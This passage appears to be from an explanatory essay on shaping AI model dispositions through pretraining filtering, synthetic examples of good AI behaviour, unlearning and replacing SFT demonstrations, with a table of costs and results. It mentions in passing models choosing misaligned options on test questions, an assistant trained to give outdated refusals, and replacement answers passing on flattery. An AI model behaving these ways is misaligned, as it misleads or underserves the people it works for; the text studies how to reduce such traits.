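The experiment by Tice and colleagues is a useful comparison because its unfiltered baseline was one of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, with the same pretraining. Their filter for text about AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and lowered the share of misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 22%. Adding examples of AI behaving well, without filtering, lowered it to 6%. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

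The filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI, so this result doesn't show that filtering out bad examples is useless. Tice and colleagues think their synthetic documents helped because many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A model that has read nothing about such situations has no example to follow. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points from the baseline, while filtering lowered them by 1 point.

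*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) extends the work on knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It treats filtering for character or values as a separate research direction. It also finds that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could restore removed material later at reasonable cost. A developer that filtered out old norms might need to do this if its model could no longer answer historical questions about them.

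### Delete, replace or retrain?

The options differ greatly in cost, and researchers have tested them on different problems:

| Method | Main cost | What tests have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn bad answers in a finished model | About as much as fine-tuning | Suppresses answers, but often leaves pretrained facts recoverable |
| Unlearn, damage and distill | 60–80% of retraining in small models | Makes relearning slow, with weaker results on a larger model |
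| Delete demonstrations and repeat SFT | A filter and a new SFT run | Had almost no effect on Gemini's doubts about the date |
| Replace demonstrations and repeat SFT | New answers and a new SFT run | Removed those doubts with 7% of answers replaced |
| Filter the corpus and pretrain again | About 20,000 hours on H100 chips for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Works well for factual knowledge, less well for dispositions |
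| Add good examples late in pretraining | About 1 billion tokens of further training | Changed dispositions more than filtering the whole corpus did |

When a norm has been withdrawn, replacing the old demonstrations is the option with the best evidence for the effort it takes. The developer of the anxiety assistant should keep the old prompts, write new answers to them and repeat SFT from the pretrained model. Starting from the current assistant would take less training, but that model has already been trained to give the old refusals. The comparison of Gemini's SFT-only and production models also suggests that SFT is the stage to change.

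Deletion is still the right choice in some cases. If a contributor withdraws consent, adding a new answer to the same prompt doesn't remove their data. If an old demonstration contains dangerous instructions, the developer should take them out whether or not a newer demonstration replaces it.

Replacement answers can also pass on unwanted traits from whoever writes them. A model that writes good advice about anxiety might also pass on a tendency to flatter or uncertainty about the current year. To check for this, the developer can take answers from two or three sources, train a separate small trial version on each source's answers, and compare the versions on subjects unrelated to anxiety. If only one version shows an odd habit, the developer can start by checking the source of its answers.
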